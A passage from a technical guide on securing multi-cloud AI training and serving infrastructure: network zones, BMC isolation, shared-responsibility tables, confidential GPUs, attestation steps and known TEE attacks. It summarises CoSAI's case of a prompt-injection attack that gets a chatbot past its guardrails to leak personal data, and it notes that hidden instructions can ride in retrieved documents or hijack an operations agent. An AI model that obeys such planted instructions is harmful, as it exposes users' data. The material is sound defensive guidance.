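2. **Place each component by its function, and list the connections it needs.** The table below gives a starting point. The two transfer servers let the weights move between clouds without giving any GPU server a route out. NVIDIA similarly requires its partners to provide dedicated servers for moving data.

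| Cloud | Component | Zone | Connections to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPU servers | Computing | Each other, training storage, Slurm |
| Training | Data and checkpoints | Storage | GPU servers, transfer server |
| Training | Slurm and job logs | Management (developer) | GPU servers, developer's administrators, operations agent |
| Training | Operations agent | Management (developer) | Job logs, Slurm's requeue function, operator's repair interface |
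| Training | BMCs | Management (operator) | Operator's administrators, through one guarded entry server |
| Training | Transfer server | Access | Training storage, serving cloud's transfer server |
| Serving | Transfer server | Access | Training cloud's transfer server, serving storage |
| Serving | Released weights | Storage | Transfer server, accelerators (read only) |
| Serving | Accelerators | Computing | Gateway, serving storage, Kubernetes control plane |
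| Serving | Gateway | Access | Internet, accelerators |
| Serving | Kubernetes control plane | Management | Accelerators, developer's administrators |

3. **For every connection between zones, name the component that can refuse it.** Security engineers call this a policy enforcement point. Block everything that isn't on the list. Some connections are easy to miss. If the operations agent's language model runs outside the cluster, for example, every log excerpt the agent sends to it crosses a boundary.

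4. **Test the boundaries from the attacker's side.** With the operators' permission, log in to a GPU server with full administrator rights and try to reach a BMC, another tenant's machine and the internet. Pair each forbidden connection with a permitted one, as the Bristol team did, because a network fault can otherwise look like a successful block. Repeat the tests after every network change.

### Two typical mistakes

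#### A management network that tenants can reach

An operator may make this mistake by carrying management traffic over the same cables as tenant traffic to save money, or by opening a route during a repair and forgetting to close it. A tenant, or an intruder using a tenant's server, can then attack the BMCs of machines the tenant has not rented.

NVIDIA requires its partners to isolate BMCs from every network that tenants can reach. The BMC network may be physically separate or a strictly separated virtual network. Administrators must connect through a hardened server, not directly from the internet or the general office network. A virtual network is cheaper, but one wrong switch setting can break the separation, so the operator of a cluster that may move to SL4 has good reason to pay for separate cables.

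The developer still needs to restart broken servers. NVIDIA's requirements include a repair interface that lets a tenant power-cycle its own servers, report faults and request replacements. In the example, the operations agent should send its requests to that interface. The training cloud can then check that the server belongs to the developer before its own software contacts the BMC.

#### A gateway for both users and administrators

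In NIST's layout, Guo and Tomlinson put both users and administrators in the access zone, so designers could easily make the mistake of running both through one gateway. They don't tell designers to do this, but they don't warn against it either. If the public gateway also has an administration page, anyone on the internet can look for flaws in that page. A successful attacker might switch off logging, remove the limits on queries or send users to a different model.

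Users and administrators need separate servers, addresses and accounts. The gateway's account should only let it send requests to the model and record them. Administrators should change the gateway's settings from the management zone. NVIDIA requires multifactor authentication on every administrative interface, and a firewall or private link in front of control interfaces such as the one for Kubernetes.

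The medical-data layout that Bristol deployed similarly puts the people who configure the system and the researchers who submit jobs on separate internal networks, each with its own interface. Both networks send outgoing traffic through one public address, so a remote system can't use the address to tell an administrator from a researcher and has to check the identity behind each request.

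## Assigning each security duty to one company or team

In the example's layout, the training cloud controls the BMCs and the developer controls Slurm, but this division leaves open who must install an urgent BMC fix and who must tell whom about a break-in. Cloud companies answer some of these questions in published documents that divide security duties between themselves and their customers. A developer that rents from two clouds has to find the duties those documents leave out, preferably before signing the contracts.

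### The cloud industry's shared responsibility model

Datadog's *Shared Responsibility Model* traces the idea of dividing security duties between a cloud provider and its customers to a May 2011 blog post by Amazon Web Services (AWS), written when companies moving to rented servers were unsure who secured what. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* still uses the same basic division. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and host software, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes its applications, data and accounts. The boundary depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual machine must patch its operating system, but AWS manages the operating system for a customer that only stores files.

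In what AWS calls a shared control, AWS and the customer have separate jobs. For example, AWS patches the infrastructure and the customer patches its own systems, so each job has one owner. Other documents use "shared" without identifying the jobs. AWS's *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock*, which concerns a service offering models from several companies, calls configuration a shared responsibility and refers the reader to the general model.

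AI strains this arrangement, which was designed for two parties. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, points out that an AI product may combine one company's model, another's cloud and a third's agent software, with an application team that had no say in any of them. After a failure, each can plausibly blame the others. One such dispute reached a Canadian court after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, and lost. CoSAI interprets the case as showing that nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot was allowed to promise.

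### CoSAI's five layers and eight roles

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers and describes eight roles. Contributors came from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic, IBM and other companies. One organisation can fill several roles, as the developer does here:

| Layer | What it covers | Roles | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
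| AI Business and Usage | Policy, regulation and acceptable risk | AI system users; AI system governance | End users; managers at the application builders and the developer |
| AI Information | Training data, user data and what agents may read | Data provider | Dataset suppliers and the developer |
| AI Application | Products and agents built on a model | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider | Application builders; the developer, for its operations agent |
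| AI Platform | Computing and model serving | AI platform provider; AI model serving | The two clouds; the developer |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting models | Model provider | The developer |

The agentic provider, which supplies the software that agents run on, also has duties in the platform layer.

The central rule of CoSAI's framework is that each activity has exactly one accountable party. Existing standards describe the security work that organisations should do, and CoSAI presents the framework as a companion that specifies who is accountable for that work.

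Who handles each duty also depends on how much the customer rents. For rented infrastructure, the closest match to the training cloud, CoSAI has the provider supply computing, storage and networks and leaves the operating system, model serving, guardrails and monitoring to the customer. The developer therefore can't assume that the training cloud's provider is watching for intruders on the servers it rents.

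### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI illustrates the rule with a prompt injection attack on a customer-service chatbot. The attacker gets past the guardrails and extracts personal data from a connected database. CoSAI assigns accountability as follows:

- **AI Model Provider:** The model's maker answers for how susceptible the model is to prompt injection, and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card, a published description of the model.
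- **AI Platform:** The cloud provider answers for isolating tenants' processes, which limits how far the damage can spread.
- **AI Application:** The application developer answers for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- **AI Information and AI Business and Usage:** The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could read and having an incident procedure.

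Suppose the chatbot needed only order numbers, but the application developer gave it access to the whole customer table. The developer then has to narrow that access, whatever the model's maker does about the model. If the organisation never classified the table as sensitive, it has to fix that separately. Both can start before they agree on who was most to blame.

The example is less helpful on who directs the response during the leak. For that, CoSAI offers a sample prompt for drafting a command structure with a language model, but the companies still have to choose a leader in advance.

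CoSAI also leaves one of the attack's entry points without a single owner. In a separate table, it assigns responsibility for each kind of text that reaches a model. On a managed platform, the customer is responsible for users' questions and the application's standing instructions, and the model provider is responsible for the built-in safety instructions. Retrieved documents, where an attacker can hide instructions, are marked "Shared". An application builder should name one owner for them.

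### What four providers publish

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, gives the most detailed of the four divisions of security duties compared here. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* is for cloud companies that follow NVIDIA's reference design, and Verda's document of the same name covers another GPU cloud. The fourth is from AWS, a large general cloud company.

| Provider | Provider's duties | Customer's duties |
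|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, managed Kubernetes | Buildings, hardware, fast network, server images, drivers and Kubernetes control plane | Jobs, containers, data and any components it installs |
| NVIDIA, for partner clouds | Everything from the building to the host operating system, virtualisation and orchestration | Tenant: its containers, outside connections and legal compliance. End user: application security, user authentication and data |
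| Verda, GPU instance | Physical infrastructure, setting up the service and a way to reach it | Operating system, network, firewall, access, encryption and backups |
| AWS, virtual machine | Everything from the building to the host operating system and virtualisation | Guest operating system, firewall settings, applications and data |

All four providers take responsibility for securing the physical infrastructure and leave most data protection to others. CoreWeave makes the customer responsible for encryption and backups, even though its own storage offers encryption. The developer therefore has to confirm that encryption is on for each storage product it uses and find out who holds the keys.

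NVIDIA gives some duties to a third party, the end user. A company running its own application on a tenant's service can reasonably answer for that application, but a person typing questions into someone else's application can't. In the example, the application builder should therefore take the end user's duties.

Some details of how CoreWeave divides duties would be easy to miss in an emergency. CoreWeave publishes new drivers and server images, but the customer decides when to install them, until a version reaches the end of its life and CoreWeave moves the customer off it. A security fix can therefore be available for weeks without protecting customers who haven't installed it. Responsibility for add-on software depends on who installed it. A customer who installs the job-queueing program Kueue has to run and maintain it, even if CoreWeave prepared the package.

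### How the boundary moves between services

The same duty can change hands when a developer switches from one type of service to another. This table shows the usual pattern:

| Duty | Bare metal | Managed Kubernetes | Model API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings and hardware | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Maintain operating system and drivers | Customer | Operator publishes; customer often installs | Operator |
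| Secure the Kubernetes control plane | Customer, if it uses Kubernetes | Operator | Operator |
| Protect weights in use | Customer | Customer | API operator |
| Control the customer's accounts and data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Customers have the most security duties on bare metal. According to Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief*, a customer with direct access to the hardware has to secure the operating system, GPU drivers, data and model weights. Cisco sells products for these jobs, so it has a reason to stress how many there are. Even so, its account matches Verda's terms for the operating system. It differs from CoreWeave's managed service, where CoreWeave is responsible for the drivers.

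With managed Kubernetes, the division of duties depends on which option the customer chooses. According to AWS's *Best Practices for Security*, AWS always runs the control plane, but its responsibility for the servers grows from one option to the next. Customers can manage their own servers, or use managed groups, for which AWS publishes patched images that the customer installs. With Fargate, AWS also secures the environment in which the containers run. With EKS Auto Mode, AWS patches the servers and replaces each one within 21 days. Regular replacement would suit the example's serving cluster better than a training job that runs for months.

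A model API leaves the customer with the fewest machines to secure, but its settings still affect who can see the customer's data. In June 2026, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through AWS's Bedrock. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* reports that customers who wanted to use them had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, with possible human review. Until then, AWS had promised that model providers never saw this data on Bedrock. Anyone with a suitable key could accept the condition for a whole account with one command. AWS had a control that could block this step, but published the instructions for it only after the launch.

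The article is openly angry, and its title overstates the matter, since the condition applied only to those two models, not all of Bedrock. Securosis accepts that choosing the setting was the customer's job, but its stronger complaint is that AWS gave customers no time to do it. The written division of duties stayed the same while the work one duty required changed overnight. A developer should ask its provider for advance notice of any change to where data goes or who can read it.

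### A duty table for the example

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a better starting point for a list of duties than providers' published terms, which omit any duty that every provider forgot. The matrix is a free spreadsheet of 243 control objectives in 18 areas, and it records who owns each objective. The alliance, an industry body, tailors its guidance to five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, application provider, AI customer and "orchestrated service provider", which runs the platform that connects models to business systems. The matrix comes with a questionnaire that can be sent to vendors. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to confirm that contracts contain the audit requirements for vendors.

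The next step is to divide the duties until each has one owner. In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, the consultant Chuvala (2026) describes a case in which one company hosts an application and another hosts the model. Both companies would be accountable for "keep the platform running", so Chuvala splits that duty into keeping the application platform running and keeping the model available. The duties in the example need to be split in the same way, because it has two clouds and several teams within the developer.

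The table below assumes that the serving cloud offers managed Kubernetes. The last column compares each duty with the four providers' published terms.

| Duty | Accountable party | Others who must act | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch BMC firmware | Each cloud, for its own servers | Server maker supplies fixes; developer moves jobs | **Unassigned** by name; operators own hardware generally |
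| Clear accelerator memory between tenants | Each cloud | Developer ends its jobs | **Unassigned** |
| Separate tenants on the network | Each cloud | Developer tests the separation | Operator |
| Patch the training servers' operating system and drivers | Developer's infrastructure team | Training cloud passes on warnings | Customer for the operating system; drivers by implication |
| Publish patched images for serving | Serving cloud | Chip maker supplies drivers | Operator |
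| Install those images | Developer's serving team | Serving cloud retires old versions | Customer, on most managed services |
| Set Slurm's scheduling and access rules | Developer's infrastructure team | Operations agent works within the rules | Customer, if it installed Slurm |
| Secure the Kubernetes control plane | Serving cloud | Developer sets its own users' permissions | Operator |
| Control encryption keys for weights and checkpoints | Developer's security team | Clouds provide encrypted storage | Customer |
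| Issue and revoke the agent's credentials | Developer's security team | Training cloud limits its repair interface | **Unassigned** by name; customer answers for its account |
| Keep BMC and network logs | Each cloud | Developer states how long it needs them | **Unassigned** |
| Keep Slurm, agent and gateway logs | Developer's security team | Serving cloud stores some of them | Customer's data, but retention period **unassigned** |
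| Copy weights between clouds | Developer's serving team | Both clouds open the agreed route | **Unassigned** |
| Notify the developer of a break-in | Each cloud | Developer supplies a monitored address | Operator, with no fixed deadline at CoreWeave |
| Delete checkpoints when the rental ends | Training cloud | Developer gives the instruction | Operator, within 180 days at CoreWeave |

The unassigned duties are the ones to raise with each cloud provider. Operators have to look after BMCs, since tenants shouldn't be able to reach them, but listing "hardware" as a duty sets no deadline for fixes. CoreWeave says elsewhere that checking everything "from firmware to container images" is becoming integral to how it brings new systems online, which is encouraging but isn't a promise about a particular server. For memory clearing, the developer can copy the reset-and-verify rule from NVIDIA's older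 reference design into the contract.

Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for everything that happens on its account, so the developer would almost certainly be responsible for what a hijacked operations agent does. The terms don't cover how to prevent a hijacking. AWS recommends giving each agent a separate identity and temporary credentials, much as Google does. The developer's security team should issue those credentials, and the infrastructure team that runs the agent should have to request them.

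Under the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) guidance, the organisation's governance staff decide whether a retention schedule applies to records of an agent's work, and the platform provider supplies adjustable controls for storing and deleting them. The developer can't make that decision for baseboard management controller (BMC) logs it never sees, so the contract should set a minimum retention period for those logs.

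After a customer closes its account and asks for deletion, CoreWeave allows a recovery period of up to 30 days, followed by up to 180 days to finish deleting the data. Copies of the weights could therefore remain on a former operator's disks for months. If the developer encrypted the weights with a key that only it holds, it can make the remaining copies unreadable at once by destroying the key.

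### Testing the one-party rule

Some duties need several parties to act. When researchers find a BMC flaw, the server maker has to write a fix, and the developer has to move its jobs off the affected servers before the training cloud installs it. The operations agent must not send jobs back to a server until the cloud has finished updating it. If any party misses its step, the flaw can stay open.

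The CoSAI framework separates accountability for a duty from the work of carrying it out. Its tables list one party as accountable for a duty and others as responsible for doing it, supporting it or not involved. For identity and access management, for example, the deploying organisation is accountable, while the cloud provider does the work. Similarly, a rule that two people must approve every export of the weights still needs one person accountable for whether it works.

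Making one party accountable for work that others do works well within one company, where a manager can order a colleague to act. It works less well between companies. The developer has no authority over the training cloud's engineers, so making it accountable for their firmware would only require it to explain their failures. The duty table therefore generally assigns each duty to the party that controls the equipment or setting. Where that party depends on others, the contract must require them to help.

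CoSAI does not always follow its own rule. It grades agents from 0, for those that only provide information, to 5, for full autonomy. At levels 4 and 5, the agentic provider and the application developer share accountability for what the agent does. An agent that restarts jobs overnight and calls a person only for exceptions fits level 4. The framework's list of evidence also gives two accountable parties for each of three layers. For rented infrastructure, its summary table labels every layer both customer-owned and provider-managed. Dividing duties more finely can fix much of this, as Chuvala argues, but a developer shouldn't copy the tables into a contract unchanged. For the operations agent, the developer should name its own infrastructure team as accountable, because that team runs the agent and sets its limits.

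#### Customers can't see what operators do

The developer can't watch the training cloud clear a GPU or patch a BMC. CoSAI therefore wants every assignment backed by evidence. Its minimum list for a cloud provider has three items:

- A SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether the company's controls worked over a period of time.
- A summary of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.
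- Stated service levels for handling incidents.

Suppliers of agent software also need to document how their agents behave and how a person can override them. For agents at levels 4 and 5, CoSAI expects shutdown tests every month or after each deployment, full action logs, and regular permission reviews. The developer should collect this evidence about its own operations agent too.

Some of this evidence is available on request. CoreWeave's *Trust Center* offers audit reports under a non-disclosure agreement, and the company hires outside firms to test its products. But none of the three items on CoSAI's minimum list specifically concerns BMC firmware or memory clearing, the two duties in the table that a tenant is least able to check, so a provider could supply them all without showing that it does either job. The developer should ask which systems the auditor examined, and request firmware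 update records and the results of the provider's own memory-clearing checks.

Customers who hold their own encryption keys don't have to trust their cloud provider as much. CoreWeave already lets customers supply their own keys for its object storage, and it scheduled Remote Key Encryption for limited release in the last quarter of 2026. With that feature, the key stays in the customer's own vault, and the customer can cut off access by revoking it. This protects stored checkpoints, but not weights in use.

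#### Small customers can't negotiate

Customers with bargaining power can get much stronger security terms, as CoreWeave's contracts show. Under its standard terms, CoreWeave promises notice of a security incident "promptly and without undue delay" and provides the service "as is". In its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, it promises immediate notice, by a fixed deadline that is redacted in the public copy. It also agrees to follow a separate set of security standards, not to materially reduce the security of the service, and to get Meta's written approval before using subcontractors. For another customer, CoreWeave agreed to cover third-party claims arising from a security incident, except to the extent that the customer caused it.

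Even Meta, like an ordinary customer, remains solely responsible for any unauthorised access to its account. A developer of any size should plan to bear the losses from a stolen password or a hijacked agent.

The framework doesn't give small customers more leverage. CoSAI states that the framework sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties, and leaves those to contracts, internal policy and the law. TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) cites a survey in which 92% of respondents thought cloud providers should help secure customers' workloads, although the traditional shared responsibility model doesn't require it.

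A small developer can still compare providers before choosing one. Cloud Temple's *Shared Responsibility Model*, for example, has a table for each service showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. The developer can send every bidder the same duty table and consider any refusal to fill in a row when judging that provider. The developer should also check that the email address it gives a provider reaches someone on duty and not a former employee, since CoreWeave, for example, sends incident notices to that address.

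If no provider will accept a duty, the developer has to record the risk as its own and decide whether it can reduce it. It can reduce the risk from uncleared memory by overwriting the accelerators' memory before it hands a server back. The risk from BMC firmware is harder to reduce, because a compromised BMC can report a false firmware version to the tenant. Without separate evidence from the hardware, the developer should keep its most sensitive models off that provider's servers.

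## Isolating workloads and checking the hardware

A tenant can't watch an operator patch firmware or clear memory, but it can protect itself in two ways that don't depend entirely on trusting the operator. It can limit how much hardware it shares with other tenants and, on some chips, withhold the key to its model weights until the server passes attestation.

### What tenants share with their neighbours

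Operators have four main ways to keep tenants apart, and all of them leave something in common.

| Each tenant gets | What separates tenants | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| A whole server | Separate hardware and network rules | Networks, building power and cooling, and any firmware changes a previous tenant left |
| A virtual machine with its own GPU | The hypervisor, software that divides up a server | Hypervisor, CPU, server firmware and power supply |
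| A container | The kernel, the core of the operating system | Kernel, GPU driver, firmware and power supply |
| Part of a GPU | Divisions inside the chip | GPU firmware, some internal circuits, power supply and often the driver |

Renting a whole server to a single tenant leaves the least for other tenants to attack. Lambda, a GPU cloud, rents whole servers with no hypervisor and says the tenant's operating system can't reach the separate processor on the network card. It also gives customers access to the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that can sign a record of what the server loaded at startup. This record helps a new tenant detect changes left by the last one. But a TPM doesn't encrypt the server's memory, so it can't stop someone with access to the hardware from reading the model weights.

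Containers are the weakest of these barriers between strangers' workloads. The GPU driver runs in the kernel that all the containers on a server share, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the driver may reach all of them. Kata Containers, an open-source project, reduces this risk by running each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes places together) in its own small virtual machine.

Dividing a single GPU, as NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature does, saves money on small jobs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study that challenged the feature's isolation by reverse-engineering the circuits that translate memory addresses. The paper mentions the study only briefly and includes no tests of the feature, so this is a reason for caution rather than proof that current chips leak.

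In the example, the developer should keep whole servers for training and ask the serving cloud for virtual machines with whole accelerators. It can use containers and divided GPUs to separate its own programs from one another.

### Keeping the operator out

None of these arrangements protects a tenant from the operator, because whoever controls an ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on the server. A confidential virtual machine prevents this by running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor does not have. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

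NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. The GPU depends on a confidential virtual machine, which holds the driver and keeps the data until it reaches the GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks most of the routes by which the host could inspect it. Gu and colleagues read the control registers of an H100, a Hopper GPU, in this mode and found that 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain their purpose. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU also denies the BMC any path to tenant data and gives it only basic health information.

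Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator with full privileges can still use an ordinary command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, with the same powers as its owner. Their system therefore releases keys to the attested application instead of the whole machine, and disables the features that would let the administrator copy the application's memory.

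*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) addresses the related problem that a cloud's Kubernetes control plane usually runs outside any TEE and could make a server start a malicious container. In the paper's design, software inside the confidential machine checks every container image against a signed list and rejects any image that isn't on it. A customer can protect a whole server as one unit or give each pod its own confidential machine. The whole-server option is simpler and suits the example, because only the developer's software runs on the serving cluster.

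### Attestation, step by step

Encrypted memory is of little use if the developer sends its weights to a server that only pretends to have it. Attestation is how the developer tells the difference. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of NVIDIA's procedure from driver code, patents and tests on an H100, because NVIDIA has published few of the details. For a model-serving job, the steps are as follows:

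1. **Measured boot.** As the confidential virtual machine starts, the CPU calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it loads. Changing the software changes the hash. The GPU starts in stages and checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. It then combines a secret built into the chip with measurements of that firmware to create the key that will sign its report.

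2. **Key exchange.** The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.

3. **Signed report.** A program called the verifier sends the GPU a new random number. The GPU includes the number in its signed report, so an attacker can't reuse an old one. The report contains 64 measurements of firmware and settings and identifies the driver version. The CPU signs a separate report about the virtual machine.

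4. **Comparison with reference values.** The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the GPU's signature to its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of approved measurements and compares each one with the report. The check fails if any measurement doesn't match.

5. **Release of the decryption key.** If both reports pass, a key service sends the key for the weights to the virtual machine. In C8s, the report also vouches for the encryption key at the other end of the connection. Without that link, an impostor could forward a genuine server's report and collect the key itself.

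6. **Encrypted transfer to the GPU.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and places them in ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU copies them into its protected memory, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them. A counter that changes with every message stops an attacker from sending old data again.

When the job ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before another machine can use the GPU. At least for GPUs in confidential mode, this takes care of clearing memory, which the published divisions of responsibility don't assign to anyone.

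Schambach and colleagues found that attesting an Intel virtual machine and its GPU took 1.16 seconds on average. Their verifier ran on the same server, used certificates stored in advance and skipped some checks that their test system didn't support, so attestation will probably take longer in a real deployment. A job normally goes through attestation only when it starts.

If automation restarts a failed job on a replacement server, that server must also pass attestation before it receives the key. An operations agent may request the restart, but it shouldn't be able to approve a server that has failed attestation.

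### Who should run the verifier

In the example, the developer should run the verifier and the key service on machines that the serving cloud doesn't control. If the serving cloud ran the only verifier, a dishonest administrator could approve a server with altered software, and the developer's key service would send the weights to it. An honest but careless operator could also expose the weights by accepting firmware with a known flaw rather than taking servers offline.

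The operator should still do its own checks. Nertney and Mandakolathur advise it to attest all its hardware before creating customers' virtual machines, to help catch tampering by earlier tenants. They recommend that the customer then attest the machine again.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026) describes a third option, the company's remote service that checks the GPU and CPU reports together. The service is separate from the cloud operator, but NVIDIA can't know which version of the developer's own software should be running. The developer therefore has to build that software in a controlled way, record its hash and add the hash to the reference values.

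A verifier can also run inside a TEE and attest itself, as in C8s and ENCLAVEX, so application builders and users can check it before they trust its results. This would let the developer place a verifier in the serving cloud without simply trusting that cloud's staff.

Wherever the verifier runs, the developer needs to test it with cases it should reject. The developer can change one file in the virtual machine's image, present a report with an old random number, or start a server with firmware it has banned. The key service should refuse the request in each case. It also needs a rule for when NVIDIA's revocation service is unavailable. Refusing every new server could prolong an outage, while accepting them all would let an attacker bypass the revocation check by blocking the connection.

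### What confidential mode costs

The best measurements on a current generation of chips come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). They ran the same work with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and an Intel CPU using TDX. NVIDIA tested its newer B300, also with TDX. Schambach and colleagues used an H200, from the older Hopper generation.

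| Source | GPUs | Model and work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, serving with standard software | 34–39% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, serving with modified software | Under 1% in the main test, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), serving | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, serving | About 1.5% less output |
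| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Two models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters, training | Steps 11–13% longer |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, serving | 1–7.5% less output |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, serving | 35–63% throughput overhead |

The gap between 39% and under 1% on the same type of chip comes mainly from software. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a piece of work, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the CPU did this about 185 times for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5.

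Two changes remove most of this slowdown. The first bundles many pieces of work into a single submission, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test. The second copies each finished token in a background task, so the GPU no longer waits for the copy. Asad and Grunseid found that serving software didn't yet include the second change as standard, so the developer should check for it before accepting any performance estimate.

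Software can't remove the slowdown caused by encrypting traffic between GPUs. On the B200s, encryption reduced bandwidth between GPUs by about 10 to 18%. Serving is less affected when answers are long, because most of the heavy traffic between GPUs occurs while the model processes the prompt. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the performance loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. The 3% in the table is the median from repeated runs at the longer length.

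The H200 result reflects an early stage of the technology, but the chips don't explain the whole difference. Schambach and colleagues used a small model with short questions and answers, so fixed overheads made up a larger share of the total. ENCLAVEX's own overhead is negligible, as they say, but their baseline is a machine already in confidential mode. A buyer deciding whether to switch that mode on needs the 35–63% figure for this set-up.

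Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops C8s, and NVIDIA sells the chips, so both companies have a reason to want the reported performance loss to be low. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance in its headline, but its own table includes a 7.5% loss. The developer should measure the loss on its own model, at its own answer lengths, before budgeting for either figure.

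#### Training on many servers

The training results come from one server, while the example's training job runs on many. Confidential mode on the B200 system blocks the direct RDMA path between GPUs and network cards, so data sent between servers has to travel through the CPU's memory and the slower encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect of this, so their 11–13% figure can't be assumed to hold for a large cluster.

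Newer hardware may help. According to NVIDIA, its Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects a rack of 72 GPUs as one unit. The company also offers a confidential bare-metal option, in which the model's owner runs and checks the environment. Industry is developing a standard to let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly with a confidential machine, but Asad and Grunseid found that their system did not yet support it. Until the training cloud can show results across many servers, the developer should plan to use whole-server isolation and TPM checks for training, and confidential mode for serving.

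Confidential mode also hides information that operations staff use, so an operations agent investigating a slow job will have less data. NVIDIA switches off performance counters and detailed GPU timing because they could reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA provides a development mode that turns the counters back on, and the verifier should reject any server in that mode that requests production weights.

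### What a valid report can miss

#### An attacker with access to the hardware

In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that defeat CPU TEEs with a device inserted between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to how the CPU encrypts memory. Under a given key, the CPU always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way, and the attacks exploit that repetition to extract secrets. Fixing this weakness requires changing the CPU hardware.

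SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail works on servers with current DDR5 memory and also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because the GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine. An attacker with keys stolen from the CPU can make an unprotected job appear protected. The developer may then send its model weights to that job, even if the GPU's encryption is intact.

Intel (2025) responded that it still does not promise protection against such physical attacks. Two months earlier, NVIDIA's white paper had listed preventing leaks through devices on the memory bus as a goal. ENCLAVEX also assumes an attacker who can probe memory, yet it depends on Intel's TEE for protection. Buyers are safer relying on Intel's narrower promise.

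Asad and colleagues state this limit more directly. In C8s, they assume that the company housing the hardware will not attack it physically, but they do not trust its software or administrators. This division is reasonable if few employees can open a server and someone else records every visit, but it is a poor one if the likely thief is a technician with access to the hardware. The serving cloud therefore still needs locked racks, vetted staff and controls on spare parts.

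An attestation report doesn't normally show where the server is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes for NVIDIA's scheme. A genuine GPU in an attacker's workshop can therefore produce a report as valid as one from a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they operate, so that a verifier can check that the host is approved as well as that the chip is genuine. This would make it easier to reject a machine from an unknown location, but the verifier would again have to trust the operator to some extent.

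#### Flaws in the CPU and GPU

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. An attacker with that secret can forge a report that the chip is running the latest firmware. The developer's verifier should therefore reject affected processor models, whatever firmware version they report.

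Gu and colleagues cite a dozen publications since 2022 on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. Updates can fix many of these flaws, but someone has to follow the manufacturers' warnings and change the verifier's rules each time. In the duty table, this job belongs to the developer's security team.

Gu and colleagues examined six routes for data between the CPU and an H100 GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but some labels and progress signals were not. A hostile host could observe patterns of activity and, in some cases, might reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers did not recover any model weights. They couldn't fully examine the route that carries users' data and the model, because NVIDIA keeps that software closed. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, and later chips or drivers may behave differently.

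#### The wrong program, correctly identified

Attestation can confirm that a server is running the version of the gateway the developer approved. If that version has a bug that writes users' conversations to an open storage folder, the server will still pass attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for trusted computing in general. A certificate can show that a particular program produced a result from a particular input, but this helps only if the program is correct.

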